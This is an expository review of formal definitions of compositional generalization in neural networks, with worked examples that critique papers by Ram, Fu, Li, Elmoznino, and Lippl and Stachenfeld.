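- An encoder e turns each token and its position into a value, usually a vector.
- A graph D(X) specifies which values to combine, and in what order.
- A processor g combines several values into one, and can be used again on its own results.
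- A read-out h turns the final value or values into the output.

Together, they give

f(X) = h(g^{⊗D(X)}(e(x₁, 1), …, e(x_L, L))),

where the symbol ⊗D(X) means that g is applied repeatedly, following the graph.

One of the paper's examples has five tokens and the structure

f(X) = h(g(g(e₁, e₂), g(g(e₃, e₄), e₅))).

To see it at work, let the tokens be the numbers 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Let the encoder and the read-out leave numbers unchanged, and let g(a, b) = 2(a − b). The steps are:

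- g(6, 4) = 4
- g(3, 2) = 2
- g(2, 1) = 2, which combines the previous result with the last token
- g(4, 2) = 4, which combines the results of the first and third steps and gives the output

Ram and colleagues also measure how complex a function is, based on how much each token can influence the output. Let c be the most by which g can magnify a change in one of its inputs, which is 2 in this case. A token's influence is

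δᵢ = Σ c^(length of path),

where the sum covers all paths from the token to the end of the graph. The number 6 goes through two steps, so its influence is 2² = 4. The number 3 goes through three, so its influence is 2³ = 8. We can check this by adding 1 to each. Changing the 6 to a 7 moves the output from 4 to 8, and changing the 3 to a 4 moves it from 4 to −4. The influences of all five tokens add up to 28, so the 3 has a relative influence of 8/28, or about 29%.

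This gives a way to compare types of networks. In a simple recurrent network that reads 16 tokens in order, the first token goes through 15 steps. In a network that combines tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, every token goes through four. With c = 2, the largest influence is 32,768 in the recurrent network and 16 in the pairwise one. In a standard transformer, each position feeds into every position of the next layer, so the total influence is large, but each token has an equal share of it.

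Two theorems connect this measure to performance. In the first, Ram and colleagues prove that a model that uses the same graph for all inputs of the same length can't closely approximate every function whose graph depends on the input, as the structure of a sentence depends on its words. In the worst case, the error is at least proportional to the maximum influence. The second theorem limits the difference between a model's average error and its training error, and the limit is looser when the maximum influence is larger.

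The definition itself is as permissive as Montague's principle. Ram and colleagues acknowledge that any function fits it if all the tokens feed into a single final step. The measure of complexity is therefore the main way to distinguish between functions. Their theorem about error has a narrower scope than the paper's term "systematic generalization" suggests. It assumes that the model already has the correct encoder and graph, so the model only has to learn g and h, not how to divide the input. It also has no term for which combinations were missing from training. Because it gives only an upper limit on the difference in error, a large influence does not prove that a model will fail.

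*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023), by Jarvis and colleagues, studies systematicity in datasets as well as in functions, as Ram and colleagues describe it. Networks made of separate modules could generalize systematically on data with separable parts, while general-purpose networks could not. But modular networks also failed if their modules did not divide the data in the right places, so a network's parts have to match those of the task. Ram and colleagues allow for overlapping parts, which the earlier work does not.

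### Simple functions of parts

We can also exclude lists like the one for "high" by measuring their length. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, suggests defining a compositional semantics as the simplest one that obeys the principle. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* applies a similar idea to representations and makes compositionality a matter of degree.

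The measure uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given y. Let Z be a network's vectors for many inputs. We describe each vector with a "sentence", a string of symbols that need not belong to any human language, and call the whole set of sentences W. A function f turns the sentences back into vectors. The compositionality of Z is

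C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The numerator is the length of the shortest description of the vectors Z from scratch, including the sentences W, the function f and any corrections where f is inaccurate. The denominator leaves out the length of describing the sentences. The shortest program that produces Z determines both W and f, so nobody chooses them, and the parts are whatever symbols give the best compression.

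Suppose we have 1,000 vectors, and sentences of three words from a vocabulary of ten. There are 1,000 possible sentences, so each takes about 10 bits to specify, or 10,000 bits in total. Suppose also that storing a vector takes 100 bits, and ignore the smaller costs. If the vectors follow no pattern, f has to store one for every possible sentence, which takes 100,000 bits:

C = (10,000 + 100,000) / 100,000 = 1.1.

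If f needs only one vector for each word and a short rule for joining them, it takes about 1,000 bits:

C = (10,000 + 1,000) / 1,000 = 11.

Zadrozny's construction would score poorly on this measure because its lists grow with the number of phrases. The language in which "blue circle" means a green triangle is slightly less compositional than English, because its function f needs the regular rule and one exception. This graded result matches intuition better than a yes-or-no definition does.

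The numerator is there because a network can be very easy to describe without combining anything, for example if it gives every input the same vector. With synthetic representations, whose true programs were known, C rose as sentences got longer and fell when the meaning of a word depended on its neighbors. It also fell when each word had a larger vector, because the extra complexity came from the words and not from combining them.

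Finding the shortest program is impossible in general, and *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* does not estimate C(Z) for any real network, but it does estimate a version in which the sentences are given. In one experiment, two networks developed a code for describing objects to each other. After ordinary training, the code scored 1, the lowest possible value, meaning the link between messages and objects was arbitrary. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and trained them on the previous generation's messages.

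Another experiment found similar scores for English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese. This is weak evidence about the languages themselves, because the sentences were machine translations of English captions, their "meanings" were vectors from a language model, and the comparison assumed that all five languages are equally expressive.

To estimate K(Z|W), the researchers trained a network on a growing set of examples and added up its errors in predicting each new one. The total is small if the network learns the mapping from few examples, so in practice the score depends partly on how well a particular network generalizes. This is in-distribution generalization, because the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. The definition itself includes no learner and doesn't divide combinations into seen and unseen, and the paper leaves the link to compositional generalization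 for future work. A representation could have a high C for the combinations in the training data and still have no sensible vectors for the others, as McCoy and colleagues suspect of some networks.

### Structure that appears only in the whole

Three of the same researchers have since proposed a different definition, which needs neither sentences nor meanings. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, consider an object x made of two parts, xₐ and x_b. For each of these, they take the model that gives the shortest overall description, where a model captures the regularities and leaves out random detail. The new structure that comes from joining the parts is

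C(xₐ, x_b → x) = K(mₓ | mₓₐ, mₓ_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole, given the models of the parts.

The main illustration is a computer program in which the same long block of code occurs once in each half. Turning the block into a reusable function wouldn't shorten either half alone, but it shortens the whole program, so joining the halves reveals new structure. If the first half already uses the block often enough to justify a function, the second half only adds more uses, and the score is near zero. The score is also near zero if the halves are unrelated, because we can describe the whole by putting the models of the two halves side by side.

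To test the definition, Elmoznino and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for 128-symbol strings with high compositionality scores at several scales. They compared these with strings selected only for having a complex model. The high-scoring strings had more deeply nested patterns but needed fewer and shorter rules. This suggests that the measure reflects reuse and hierarchy, not just complexity, although they had to approximate Kolmogorov complexity.

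The definition doesn't say how to divide an object into parts. The researchers divide strings by repeatedly cutting them in half. They suggest that the natural division might be the one with the highest total score, but leave this open. The grammars for numerals show why the choice of division matters.

A high score also doesn't mean that a learner will generalize. Let xₐ be pictures from the eight seen cells of the color-and-shape grid, and let x_b be pictures of blue circles. If the best model of the seen cells already contains the colors, the shapes and the rule for combining them, the blue circles add no new structure and the score is close to zero. A learner has the best chance of getting the blue circles right in this case, because a high score would mean that they involve something missing from the training data. Even with a score of zero, success depends on whether the learner finds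 that best model. A network might instead learn a separate pattern for each of the eight cells and have nothing to apply to the ninth.

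## Can compositional generalization be defined without naming a task?

Most general definitions of compositionality describe a language, a function or a representation, but not the learner. In *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (2024), Fu, Zhang and colleagues tried to define compositional generalization itself in a way that would fit any task.

They object that earlier definitions are too narrow. The idea that people can produce endless sentences from known words is hard to apply outside language and has no formal framework. They consider Wiedemer and colleagues' definition confined to images of objects, and Zhao and colleagues' definition confined to reinforcement learning. Dong and Ma's definition isn't tied to one field, but it puts strict limits on the data. Without a general definition, they argue, we can't tell which findings hold for compositional generalization in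 general and which hold only for a particular task.

The complaint about Wiedemer and colleagues seems overstated. Their equation doesn't mention images, and their theorem applies to anything that meets its conditions.

Fu and colleagues divide the assumptions behind earlier theories into two groups. Task assumptions describe the problem, for example that a picture consists of overlaid objects. Method assumptions describe the learner, for example that it fits its training data. Fu and colleagues want to remove the task assumptions because these limit which problems a theory covers. They are less concerned about method assumptions, since people design the methods and can change them. The division is useful, but some assumptions concern both the task and the method. For example, Wiedemer and colleagues require the model to use the same composition function as the process that made the images.

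### One distribution for each combination

The definition starts from two informal conditions. First, every example must come from well-defined concepts fixed in advance, because otherwise there would be nothing to combine. Second, a clear rule must connect the examples, so that one can generalize by systematically producing unseen examples from seen ones.

To make this formal, let A and B be two sets of concepts, such as colors and shapes, and let E be the set of all pairs (a, b). For each pair, P_{a,b} is the distribution of the examples z that show a and b. In the grid, P_{blue,circle} gives the probability of every possible picture of a blue circle. Fu and colleagues call these "compositional distributions" if they meet two conditions:

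1. For any two different pairs, supp P_{a₁,b₁} ∩ supp P_{a₂,b₂} = ∅.
2. For any two pairs, there is a measurable bijection T_{a₁→a₂, b₁→b₂} such that P_{a₁,b₁}(z) = P_{a₂,b₂}(T_{a₁→a₂, b₁→b₂}(z)) for every z in the support of P_{a₁,b₁}. If the two pairs are the same, T leaves z unchanged.

Under the first condition, no example may belong to two cells, even if both cells are in the training data. In the second condition, a "bijection" is a one-to-one matching, and "measurable" is a technical requirement that lets us calculate probabilities. T must match each example in one cell with an equally probable example in the other.

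Suppose each cell of the color-and-shape grid contains pictures of one object at 100 equally likely positions. No picture belongs to two cells, so the first condition holds. T can turn red circles into blue squares by changing the color and outline and keeping the position. This matches 100 pictures with 100 others, each with a probability of 1/100 in its cell, so the second condition holds too.

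In the paper's robot example, A contains ways of walking and B contains ways of handling objects. Training covers slow walking with picking up objects, regular walking with picking up objects, and slow walking with stacking. The test should then be regular walking with stacking, although the paper prints the label of the third training combination instead, apparently by mistake. T would change slow walking to regular walking in each stacking example. A value can also be empty, so a robot can practice walking without handling anything. The "jump" split of SCAN fits this pattern, because "jump" appears in training only on its own.

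The two conditions describe a family of distributions and do not restrict which pairs the learner has seen. If training contained only red circles, the other eight pairs would still pose a compositional generalization problem.

### When a problem counts as solvable

Success comes in through a second definition. Let S be the seen pairs and U the unseen ones, let F be the set of functions that a learner can choose from, and let f_S be the function it learns from unlimited data on the seen pairs. A problem is solvable if there is a learning algorithm that achieves

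err(P_U, f_S) = O(ε), where ε = max_{(a,b)∈E} min_{f∈F} err(P_{a,b}, f).

Here err is the average error. To find ε, we take the lowest error that any function in F achieves on each cell, then pick the largest of these errors. If the lowest error is 1% for eight cells and 3% for the ninth, ε is 3%. The error on unseen pairs can then be at most a constant multiple of 3%. Because the learner has unlimited data on the seen pairs, a shortage of examples can't explain a failure.

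Solvability is a weaker requirement than it looks, because one suitable algorithm is enough to meet it. An algorithm could ignore its training data and always return the same function. If that function happens to be right for the unseen pairs, the problem is solvable. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, mentions a similar loophole, a network whose initial weights already give every correct answer, so it never needs training. To make solvability a meaningful requirement, we would have to choose the algorithm first and then test it on a range of problems.

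*On the Statistical Mechanisms of Distributional Compositional Generalization* (Fu and Zheng, 2025), a later paper by two of the same authors, puts more weight on the match between algorithm and problem. It argues that a learning algorithm's ability to combine knowledge depends partly on its compatibility with the composition rule. It uses a new name, "distributional compositional generalization", for the ability to handle new distributions by using concepts learned from other distributions.

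### Nine unrelated photographs

The 2024 paper doesn't test the definition on awkward cases, but they are easy to construct. For example, each cell of the three-by-three grid could hold a different, unrelated photograph: a bridge for the red circle, a teapot for the red square, a volcano for the blue circle, a violin for the blue square, and so on. Each cell's distribution gives its photograph a probability of 1. No photograph appears twice, so the first condition holds. T replaces one photograph with another, and both have a probability of 1, so the second condition holds too.

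The ninth photograph can't be inferred from the other eight. If they come from a collection of 1,000, any of the other 992 could fill the last cell without breaking either condition. A learner could only guess, yet this meets the formal definition of a compositional generalization problem. It is even solvable, because for each of the 992 photographs there is an algorithm that always produces it.

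The informal version of the second condition required a clear rule, but the formal version requires only that some function exist, and a list of replacements is a function. Zadrozny's list for "high" made the principle of compositionality trivial in much the same way. The first condition doesn't help, because it guarantees only that each photograph belongs to one cell. It excludes the irregular language in which "blue circle" means a green triangle only because the green triangle already has its own cell, so it would allow a language in which "blue circle" meant a purple star.

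This definition suits one of the paper's aims, which is to prove a "no free lunch" theorem about all possible rules taken together, but it is too broad to describe what researchers mean by compositional generalization.

### Ordinary tasks that fail the conditions

The definition also excludes tasks that most researchers would want to include. Suppose the concepts are shapes and rotations, and the rotations are 0 and 90 degrees. A circle looks the same at both angles, so two cells contain the same pictures and the first condition fails. A task used later in the paper has the same problem. Its concepts are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and each example is the product of two of them, so 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12. Programs can overlap too. Pruthi and colleagues note that a recursive and an iterative program for the Fibonacci numbers produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

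Whether the overlap matters depends on the task. In a recognition task, the condition excludes the question of how far a circle has turned, which nobody can tell from a picture. The overlap does no harm in a drawing task, because a circle rotated by 90 degrees is as easy to draw as any other circle.

One fix is to make the label part of the example, so that the same picture labeled "0 degrees" and "90 degrees" counts as two examples. But then no two cells can overlap, so the first condition is always true. Westerståhl's pairing of each expression with its meaning makes the principle of compositionality always true in the same way. It seems better to compare combinations of concepts instead of pictures, as *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* does when it requires only that the combinations in training and test differ. An example may then no longer show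 which concepts it contains, so a recognition test needs a separate check that its questions have answers.

The second condition fails when two cells have different numbers of equally likely variants. In an example from Fu and colleagues, T changes the shape and size of an object in an image but keeps its position. On a canvas of three by three pixels, a one-pixel square fits in nine positions, but a two-by-two square fits in only four. If all positions are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/9 for the small square and 1/4 for the large one, and nine pictures cannot be matched one-to-one with four. The robot could have the same problem, because with ten objects there are ten ways to pick one up but 90 ways to stack one on another.

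For continuous quantities, the result depends on how we read the equation. Suppose a small object can appear anywhere along a line two units long, and a large one anywhere along a line one unit long. The condition fails if we compare probability densities point by point, because the densities are 1/2 and 1 and no function can match them. We could instead let T stretch the shorter line and require only that matching regions have the same total probability. The paper uses this looser matching elsewhere, but it would make the second condition exclude nothing. Any two continuous distributions on a line match if we send the median of one to the median of the other and do the same for every other percentile. A standard theorem of measure theory extends this to images and other data with many dimensions.

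Letting T be random would allow for unequal numbers of variants, but it would make the condition trivial again, because T could ignore the picture it receives and draw a new one at random from the target cell. Both conditions therefore rule out very little once they are loose enough to admit ordinary tasks, and a useful definition has to restrict the rule in some other way.

### Limiting which rules are possible

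One option is to allow only rules from a chosen set, and to require that if two rules in the set give the same distributions for the seen pairs, they also give the same distributions for the unseen pairs. The nine photographs fail this test if the set contains every possible list. The color-and-shape grid passes if the set contains only rules that give each shape an outline and each color a filling. For one of their later theorems, Fu and colleagues similarly assume that one can recover the rule from the seen data.

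Choosing such a set of rules requires knowing about outlines and fillings, and the same set would be useless for sorting strings. The general definition then becomes a template that needs a different set of rules for each task.

If the training tasks are well chosen, a learner may need to see only a small fraction of all possible tasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) studies tasks made of a sequence of steps, where each step is one of several subtasks. Ten possible subtasks at each of five steps give 100,000 tasks. The paper proves that the number of training tasks a learner needs grows only about as fast as the number of subtasks, provided the data make it possible to identify the subtasks. However, the learner also receives demonstrations of each new task, so it doesn't have to work out the task from a description alone.

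Instead of choosing a set by hand, we could prefer the rule with the shortest description. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* takes this approach to representations. The photographs need nine separate entries, while the regular grid needs only three colors, three outlines and a rule for filling them in. This approach avoids naming a task, but no algorithm can compute the shortest description in general, and real learners may favor other rules.

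Using learnability as the criterion creates a different problem. If a rule counted as compositional only when a learner could extend it to unseen combinations, every compositional problem would be solvable by definition. We could then no longer explain a learner's success by saying that the rule is compositional. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* notes that some researchers already define compositionality by this kind of success.

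Any such requirement also depends on which cells the learner has seen. Ram and colleagues assume that the parts of a test input have occurred in training inputs, but not in that combination. Uselis and colleagues leave open which training sets are acceptable and call the collection of acceptable sets a "validity class". In the nine-cell grid, 264 training sets leave out at least one cell but still include every color and every shape. One of them contains only red circles, blue squares and green triangles, so color and shape always change together.

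### One rule for many pairs

The formal definition allows a separate T for every two cells, so another option is to make one rule serve many pairs. Fu and colleagues describe a condition of this kind, although they don't require it of every problem:

T_{a₁→a₂, b₁→b₂} = T_{a₁→a₂} ∘ T_{b₁→b₂} = T_{b₁→b₂} ∘ T_{a₁→a₂}.

The symbol ∘ means doing one operation after the other. In the grid, changing the color and changing the shape become separate operations, and their order doesn't matter. The paper says that problems without this property have a "generative effect".

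The nine photographs can meet this condition too. Let "red to blue" be a list that replaces each photograph in the red row with the one in the same column of the blue row, so the bridge becomes the volcano and the teapot becomes the violin. Let "circle to square" replace the bridge with the teapot and the volcano with the violin. Applying both operations to the bridge gives the violin in either order. Each operation covers several pairs, but it is still a list with a separate entry for each photograph, so seeing the teapot become the violin doesn't help anyone predict what the bridge will become.

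Fu and Liu, in their work on reinforcement learning, require both the concepts and the rules that combine them to have occurred in training. For example, "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" together contain everything needed for "jump twice and turn left". If every photograph has its own rule, the ninth rule never occurs in training, and this definition excludes the grid. But the definition still depends on what counts as one rule, because the grid would meet it if someone described the whole grid as a single rule, "look up the photograph".

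We can settle that question by fixing a mathematical form. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan et al., 2025) uses classifiers that compute a score by adding a separate term for each attribute. It proves that these classifiers generalize to unseen combinations in a special "affine hull" of the seen ones. Roughly, these are the combinations we can reach by adding and subtracting seen ones, as in the earlier arithmetic with color and shape vectors. We can reach the whole grid this way from 204 of the 264 training sets that include every color and shape. If the training set has only red circles, blue squares and green triangles, we can't reach any other cell.

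Additive rules are too narrow for a general definition, though. In *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study transitive equivalence, in which a learner must infer that A matches C from "A matches B" and "B matches C". The task isn't additive, but they show that networks can generalize on it if they learn their own representations. A definition limited to additive rules would not count this as compositional generalization.

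### Familiar steps

Li, who cites the later paper by Fu and Zheng, starts from a different definition that also names no task. It treats a solution as a graph of components, each of which takes some values and returns another. For a test to qualify, there must be graphs that give the right answer for every example, and each component may receive only inputs in the test that it also received in training. The whole input is new, but every step is familiar. A model then generalizes compositionally if getting every training example right implies getting every test example right. (Taken literally, a model that gets a training example wrong also qualifies, so Li adds the assumption that all the training answers are right.)

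In Li's smallest example, the inputs are three binary digits and the output is

y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The table includes z, the result of the first step, which the network never sees.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | z | y | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | training |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | training |
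| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **test** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **test** |

For the test input 100, the first step combines 1 and 0, as it does for 101. The second step combines the result, 1, with 0, as it does for 010.

An ordinary network got all the training examples right and both test examples wrong in each of 25 runs. Since there are only two possible answers, it must have treated 100 like 101 and 110 like 111, ignoring the third digit whenever the first was 1. A network built with the right two steps always got both test examples right, provided that training also discouraged it from storing unnecessary distinctions. Test accuracy fell to zero when Li removed the two-step structure, this part of the training, or the training examples 001 and 011.

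Li proves that a model is guaranteed to generalize in this way if and only if its graph matches a suitable reference graph and its internal values make the same distinctions as the reference graph's. The "only if" half is less informative than it sounds, because it assumes that the components of such a model receive only familiar inputs, and a model that gives all the right answers under this assumption can serve as its own reference graph.

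Whether this definition excludes the nine photographs depends on how we describe them. If each photograph is a single output value, familiar steps can never produce a new one. But that also rules out a normal picture of a blue circle unless an identical picture appeared in training. If each pixel is a separate output, the normal picture becomes possible, but so do the photographs, because Li allows the graph to differ between examples. Suppose one component turns "blue" into a white pixel, another turns "blue" into a black pixel, and the graph for the blue square uses both. We can then make almost any black-and-white picture for the blue circle by choosing which component feeds each pixel, so the graph itself contains the answer.

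Using one graph for every example would prevent this, but sentences with different structures may need different graphs. Li points out that a single program, such as a parser, could handle all of them. But someone would have to know the right program, and Li regards this need for prior knowledge as unavoidable.

### More concepts, and concepts inside concepts

Fu and colleagues write that their definition extends easily beyond two concepts, which is true for any fixed number. If the objects in the grid also came in three sizes, there would be 27 cells instead of nine, and the two conditions would stay the same. Sentences, however, have no fixed number of parts. The empty value can stand for missing modifiers up to some limit, but productivity involves sentences that exceed the limit reached in training. We could treat a whole phrase such as "the cake on the table" as one member of A, but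 then the definition would not cover the phrase's own parts.

The separate sets A and B cause another difficulty. For sentences like "John loves Mary", A could contain the subjects and B the objects. John would be in both sets, but the definition doesn't connect John the subject with John the object. For a learner that has seen John only as a subject, "Mary loves John" would contain an unknown concept, so the standard example of systematicity would no longer be a new combination of known parts.

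Li's graphs handle repetition better, because the same component can appear in several places and a graph can grow with its input. They cover longer inputs in some tasks but not in others. If we extend the example with ⊕ to a string of 100 digits, every intermediate result is still 0 or 1, so the component can receive only four different inputs, and training on short strings can include all of them. But with Zadrozny's rule for numerals, 10N + D, longer numerals keep producing values of N that the component has never received. To get from 27 to 274, for example, it has to receive 27 and 4 together. Li's definition therefore excludes applying this rule to new, longer numerals, although a person who knows the rule can apply it to a numeral of any length.

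## Can one learning method succeed on every compositional task?

Fu and colleagues wanted a broad definition partly to ask what a general solution to compositional generalization would look like. They conclude that none exists, based on a "no free lunch" theorem they prove. Theorems of this kind show that all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally.

### Twelve pictures for nine cells

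In the theorem, each rule T counts as a separate problem, and a method consists of a learning algorithm and the set of functions it can choose from. There are three assumptions:

1. Any two different functions that the algorithm might learn correspond to different rules.
2. For every possible rule, the set contains a function that fits it without error.
3. The algorithm has unlimited data from the seen cells and makes no errors on them.

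A learning method has some probability of recovering each rule from the seen cells. Fu and colleagues conclude that the sum of these probabilities over all rules is the same for any two methods with equally large sets of functions.

For example, suppose there are only 12 possible pictures: a circle, a square and a triangle in each of red, blue, green and yellow. Each of the nine cells in the color-and-shape grid holds a different picture. If the eight seen cells hold the pictures we would expect, the formal definition of a compositional problem allows the "blue circle" cell to hold any of the four remaining pictures, which are the blue circle and the three yellow shapes.

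A method that guesses any one of the four pictures, such as the blue circle, is right under one of these four rules, so it averages one quarter. A method that guesses at random also averages one quarter, because its probabilities for the four pictures add up to 1. This holds whatever the seen cells contain. There are 19,958,400 ways to fill the eight seen cells with different pictures from the 12, and each leaves four possibilities for the ninth cell, which makes 79,833,600 rules. Every method gets an average of 19,958,400 of these rules right.

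This argument does not need the printed proof's false opening claim that an algorithm without data must choose every function with equal probability. Such an algorithm could always choose the same function, though the sum would not change.

Fu and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for methods that use information about a particular kind of task. The theorem supports this only when success means recovering the rule exactly. Near misses count as failures, so a yellow circle is as wrong as a yellow triangle.

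### Not all rules are equally likely

The tie matters in practice only if we expect to meet all rules equally often. Three of the four rules in the example pair the label "blue circle" with a yellow shape, and hardly anyone would need to learn such a rule.

According to one of the original no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs averages 50% across all possible ways of assigning two labels to a set of inputs. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply that almost none of these assignments has a pattern. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. If we choose a string of bits at random, the chance that a program at least 30 bits shorter can produce it is at most about 1 in 537 million.

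Real datasets usually have patterns, and neural networks seem to be biased toward them. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favored the correct labels over random ones. Both GPT-3 and untrained language models with random weights favored number sequences that short formulas can generate.

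A learner that prefers simple rules would choose the blue circle, because a rule with no exceptions has a shorter description. This is a good reply to the theorem, but it doesn't show that neural networks generalize compositionally, because the experiments did not test unseen combinations of concepts. Small networks trained from scratch also fail SCAN's "jump" split, even though SCAN's rules are very short. A preference for simple rules helps only if the rules that are simple for the network are the ones we want it to learn.

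### A bound that proves too much

Fu and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a learner can do on unseen combinations than on its training examples:

|error on unseen cells − error on training examples| ≤ G + κₙ L Φ(I(f_S; T | P_S)) + O(ε),

where Φ(x) = √min(x/2, 1 − e⁻ˣ).

Both errors are averages. G is any standard upper bound on the difference between the training examples and new examples from the seen cells. L is the largest possible error, and κₙ is a correction for limited data that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. As before, ε is the best achievable error on the hardest cell.

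The important term in the bound is I(f_S; T | P_S), the mutual information between the learned function f_S and the rule T, given the distributions P_S of the seen cells. It measures how much f_S reveals about T beyond what P_S already reveals. Fu and colleagues interpret the bound to mean that a learner is likely to generalize well when this term is small.

Read in the ordinary way, however, the term is always zero for a learner trained only on the seen cells. The learner has no other source of information about the rule, so once we know what those cells contain, the learned function adds nothing. With unlimited data, the bound would then guarantee that every learner that fits the seen cells succeeds on every compositional problem, which contradicts the no-free-lunch theorem. In the example with 12 pictures, ε is zero, but a learner that guesses at random among the last four pictures is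 wrong 75% of the time.

The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't resolve the contradiction. It starts with a sensible quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what a learner would learn from all the cells and what it learns from the seen ones. In the example, a learner that has seen all nine cells always chooses the right picture, while the random guesser chooses it a quarter of the time. The divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39, and Φ(1.39) is about 0.83, which is a correct upper bound on the actual error of 0.75.

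The proof then rewrites the divergence as mutual information, with what the paper calls "some misuses" of notation. The last step replaces the learner that saw all the cells with the one that saw only some. In the example, this changes the term from 1.39 to zero.

The version with the divergence seems sound, but it is less useful. Calculating it requires knowing what the learner would have learned from the unseen combinations. It implies that a learner generalizes well if seeing those combinations would hardly have changed what it learned, which is close to restating what it means to generalize well.

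### Multiplication and the generative effect

Fu and colleagues then distinguish problems that have an independent operation for each factor from problems with a "generative effect", where, roughly, the whole is more than the sum of its parts. They leave the second group for future research.

Fu and colleagues use the multiplication of two whole numbers, a and b, as an example of a generative effect. If b changes from 3 to 5, the product increases by 2 when a is 1 and by 4 when a is 2. The increase depends on a, so they conclude that the operations are not independent.

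This example fails for two reasons. First, some products coincide, such as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6, which already breaks the paper's own definition of a compositional problem. We can fix this by choosing a from 1 and 2, and b from 3 and 5, because all four products are then different:

| | b = 3 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 3 | 5 |
| a = 2 | 6 | 10 |

But the two changes are independent if we describe them as multiplications. Changing b from 3 to 5 multiplies the product by 5/3, whatever a is, and changing a from 1 to 2 doubles it, whatever b is. In either order, the two operations turn 3 into 10. The effect of changing b seemed to depend on a only because the paper described it as an addition.

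The difficulty isn't specific to multiplication. If no example belongs to two cells, we can tell which cell each example comes from, so a single operation can treat every cell differently. We can also make the operations give the same result in either order by choosing one cell and matching its examples one-to-one with those of every other cell, as the definition allows. Each operation then takes an example to one with the same partner in the chosen cell. Every problem that meets the definition therefore has some independent rule, just as the nine unrelated photographs do.

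The idea of a generative effect makes sense only if we restrict the operations. For example, multiplication has a generative effect if an operation may only add a fixed number, but not if it may also multiply by a fixed number. Fu and colleagues suggest that redefining the concepts can remove a generative effect. Taking logarithms does this for multiplication, because log(a × b) = log a + log b.

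### Telling the operations apart

Fu and colleagues state that problems with independent rules have a solution under three further assumptions. The training data must include every value of each factor. The learner must be able to represent any function. The rule must be "identifiable", which means that we can recover the separate operation for each factor from any two seen cells.

The paper gives no proof, but the idea is simple. If we know the operation "red to blue", we can apply it to a red circle and get a blue circle. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the operation, and assuming identifiability removes that difficulty.

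Suppose the training data contain only red circles, blue squares and green triangles. Every color and shape occurs, so the first assumption holds. Comparing red circles with blue squares shows what happens when both color and shape change, but not which part of the change is due to color. Identifiability is the assumption that we can tell which part is due to color, and we can if we already know that color affects the fill and shape affects the outline.

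Independence can't replace the identifiability assumption. The nine photographs have an independent rule and satisfy the other two assumptions, so only identifiability excludes them.

In the paper's literal sense of "solvable", the theorem needs much less, because an algorithm that always returns the right function counts as a solution. An algorithm that works out the function from its data needs identifiability, which is an assumption about the task. The general theory therefore does not remove the need for information about the task.

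### Models that add up what they know

Another approach is to choose a type of learner and work out which rules it can extend. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) does this for kernel models, which keep their internal features fixed and learn only how much weight to give each one. Neural networks behave similarly under some conditions, such as when they are very wide.

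The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many concepts they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model can only add up values for the concepts and combinations it has seen. With two concepts, its output for a training example is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b),

but for an unseen pair it is only

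f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b).

The term f₁₂ lets the model memorize any training set, whatever the rule, but it has no value for a pair that the model hasn't seen.

Multiplication is a problem for this type of learner because it can't choose a more suitable operation. If it fits the products 3, 5 and 6 from the earlier table by addition alone, it predicts 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 for the missing product, which is 10. It also can't generally infer that A matches C from A matching B and B matching C. But it can learn an order. If A ranks above B and B above C, it can give each item a number and compare A with C by subtraction.

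With more than two concepts, a kernel model can do more because it can reuse smaller combinations. For example, in one task, a context determines which of two features gives the answer. The model can handle new pairs of features if training included each feature in each context, since it can store a value for every feature-context pair.

Even when a rule is within reach, the model may not learn it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this can happen. In a "memorization leak", the model uses f₁₂ for part of the answer during training, so f₁ and f₂ end up too small. For a task in which the model adds two hidden numbers, the prediction for an unseen pair is m times the correct sum, where

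m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values that appear in training in combination with all the others. S measures how strongly the features represent single concepts instead of whole pairs, and is at most 0.5. If S = 0.4 and p = 1, then m is 2/3, so the model predicts about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With p = 4, the prediction rises to 6.2. The prediction is exactly right only when S reaches 0.5.

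The second failure is a "shortcut bias". In the hardest version of the context task, a model could get two thirds of the training answers right from the context alone because of the combinations missing from training. Models that relied on this shortcut and memorized the exceptions failed on the test. In an easier version, the context alone gave the right answer for only 9/16 of the training data, and many more models generalized.

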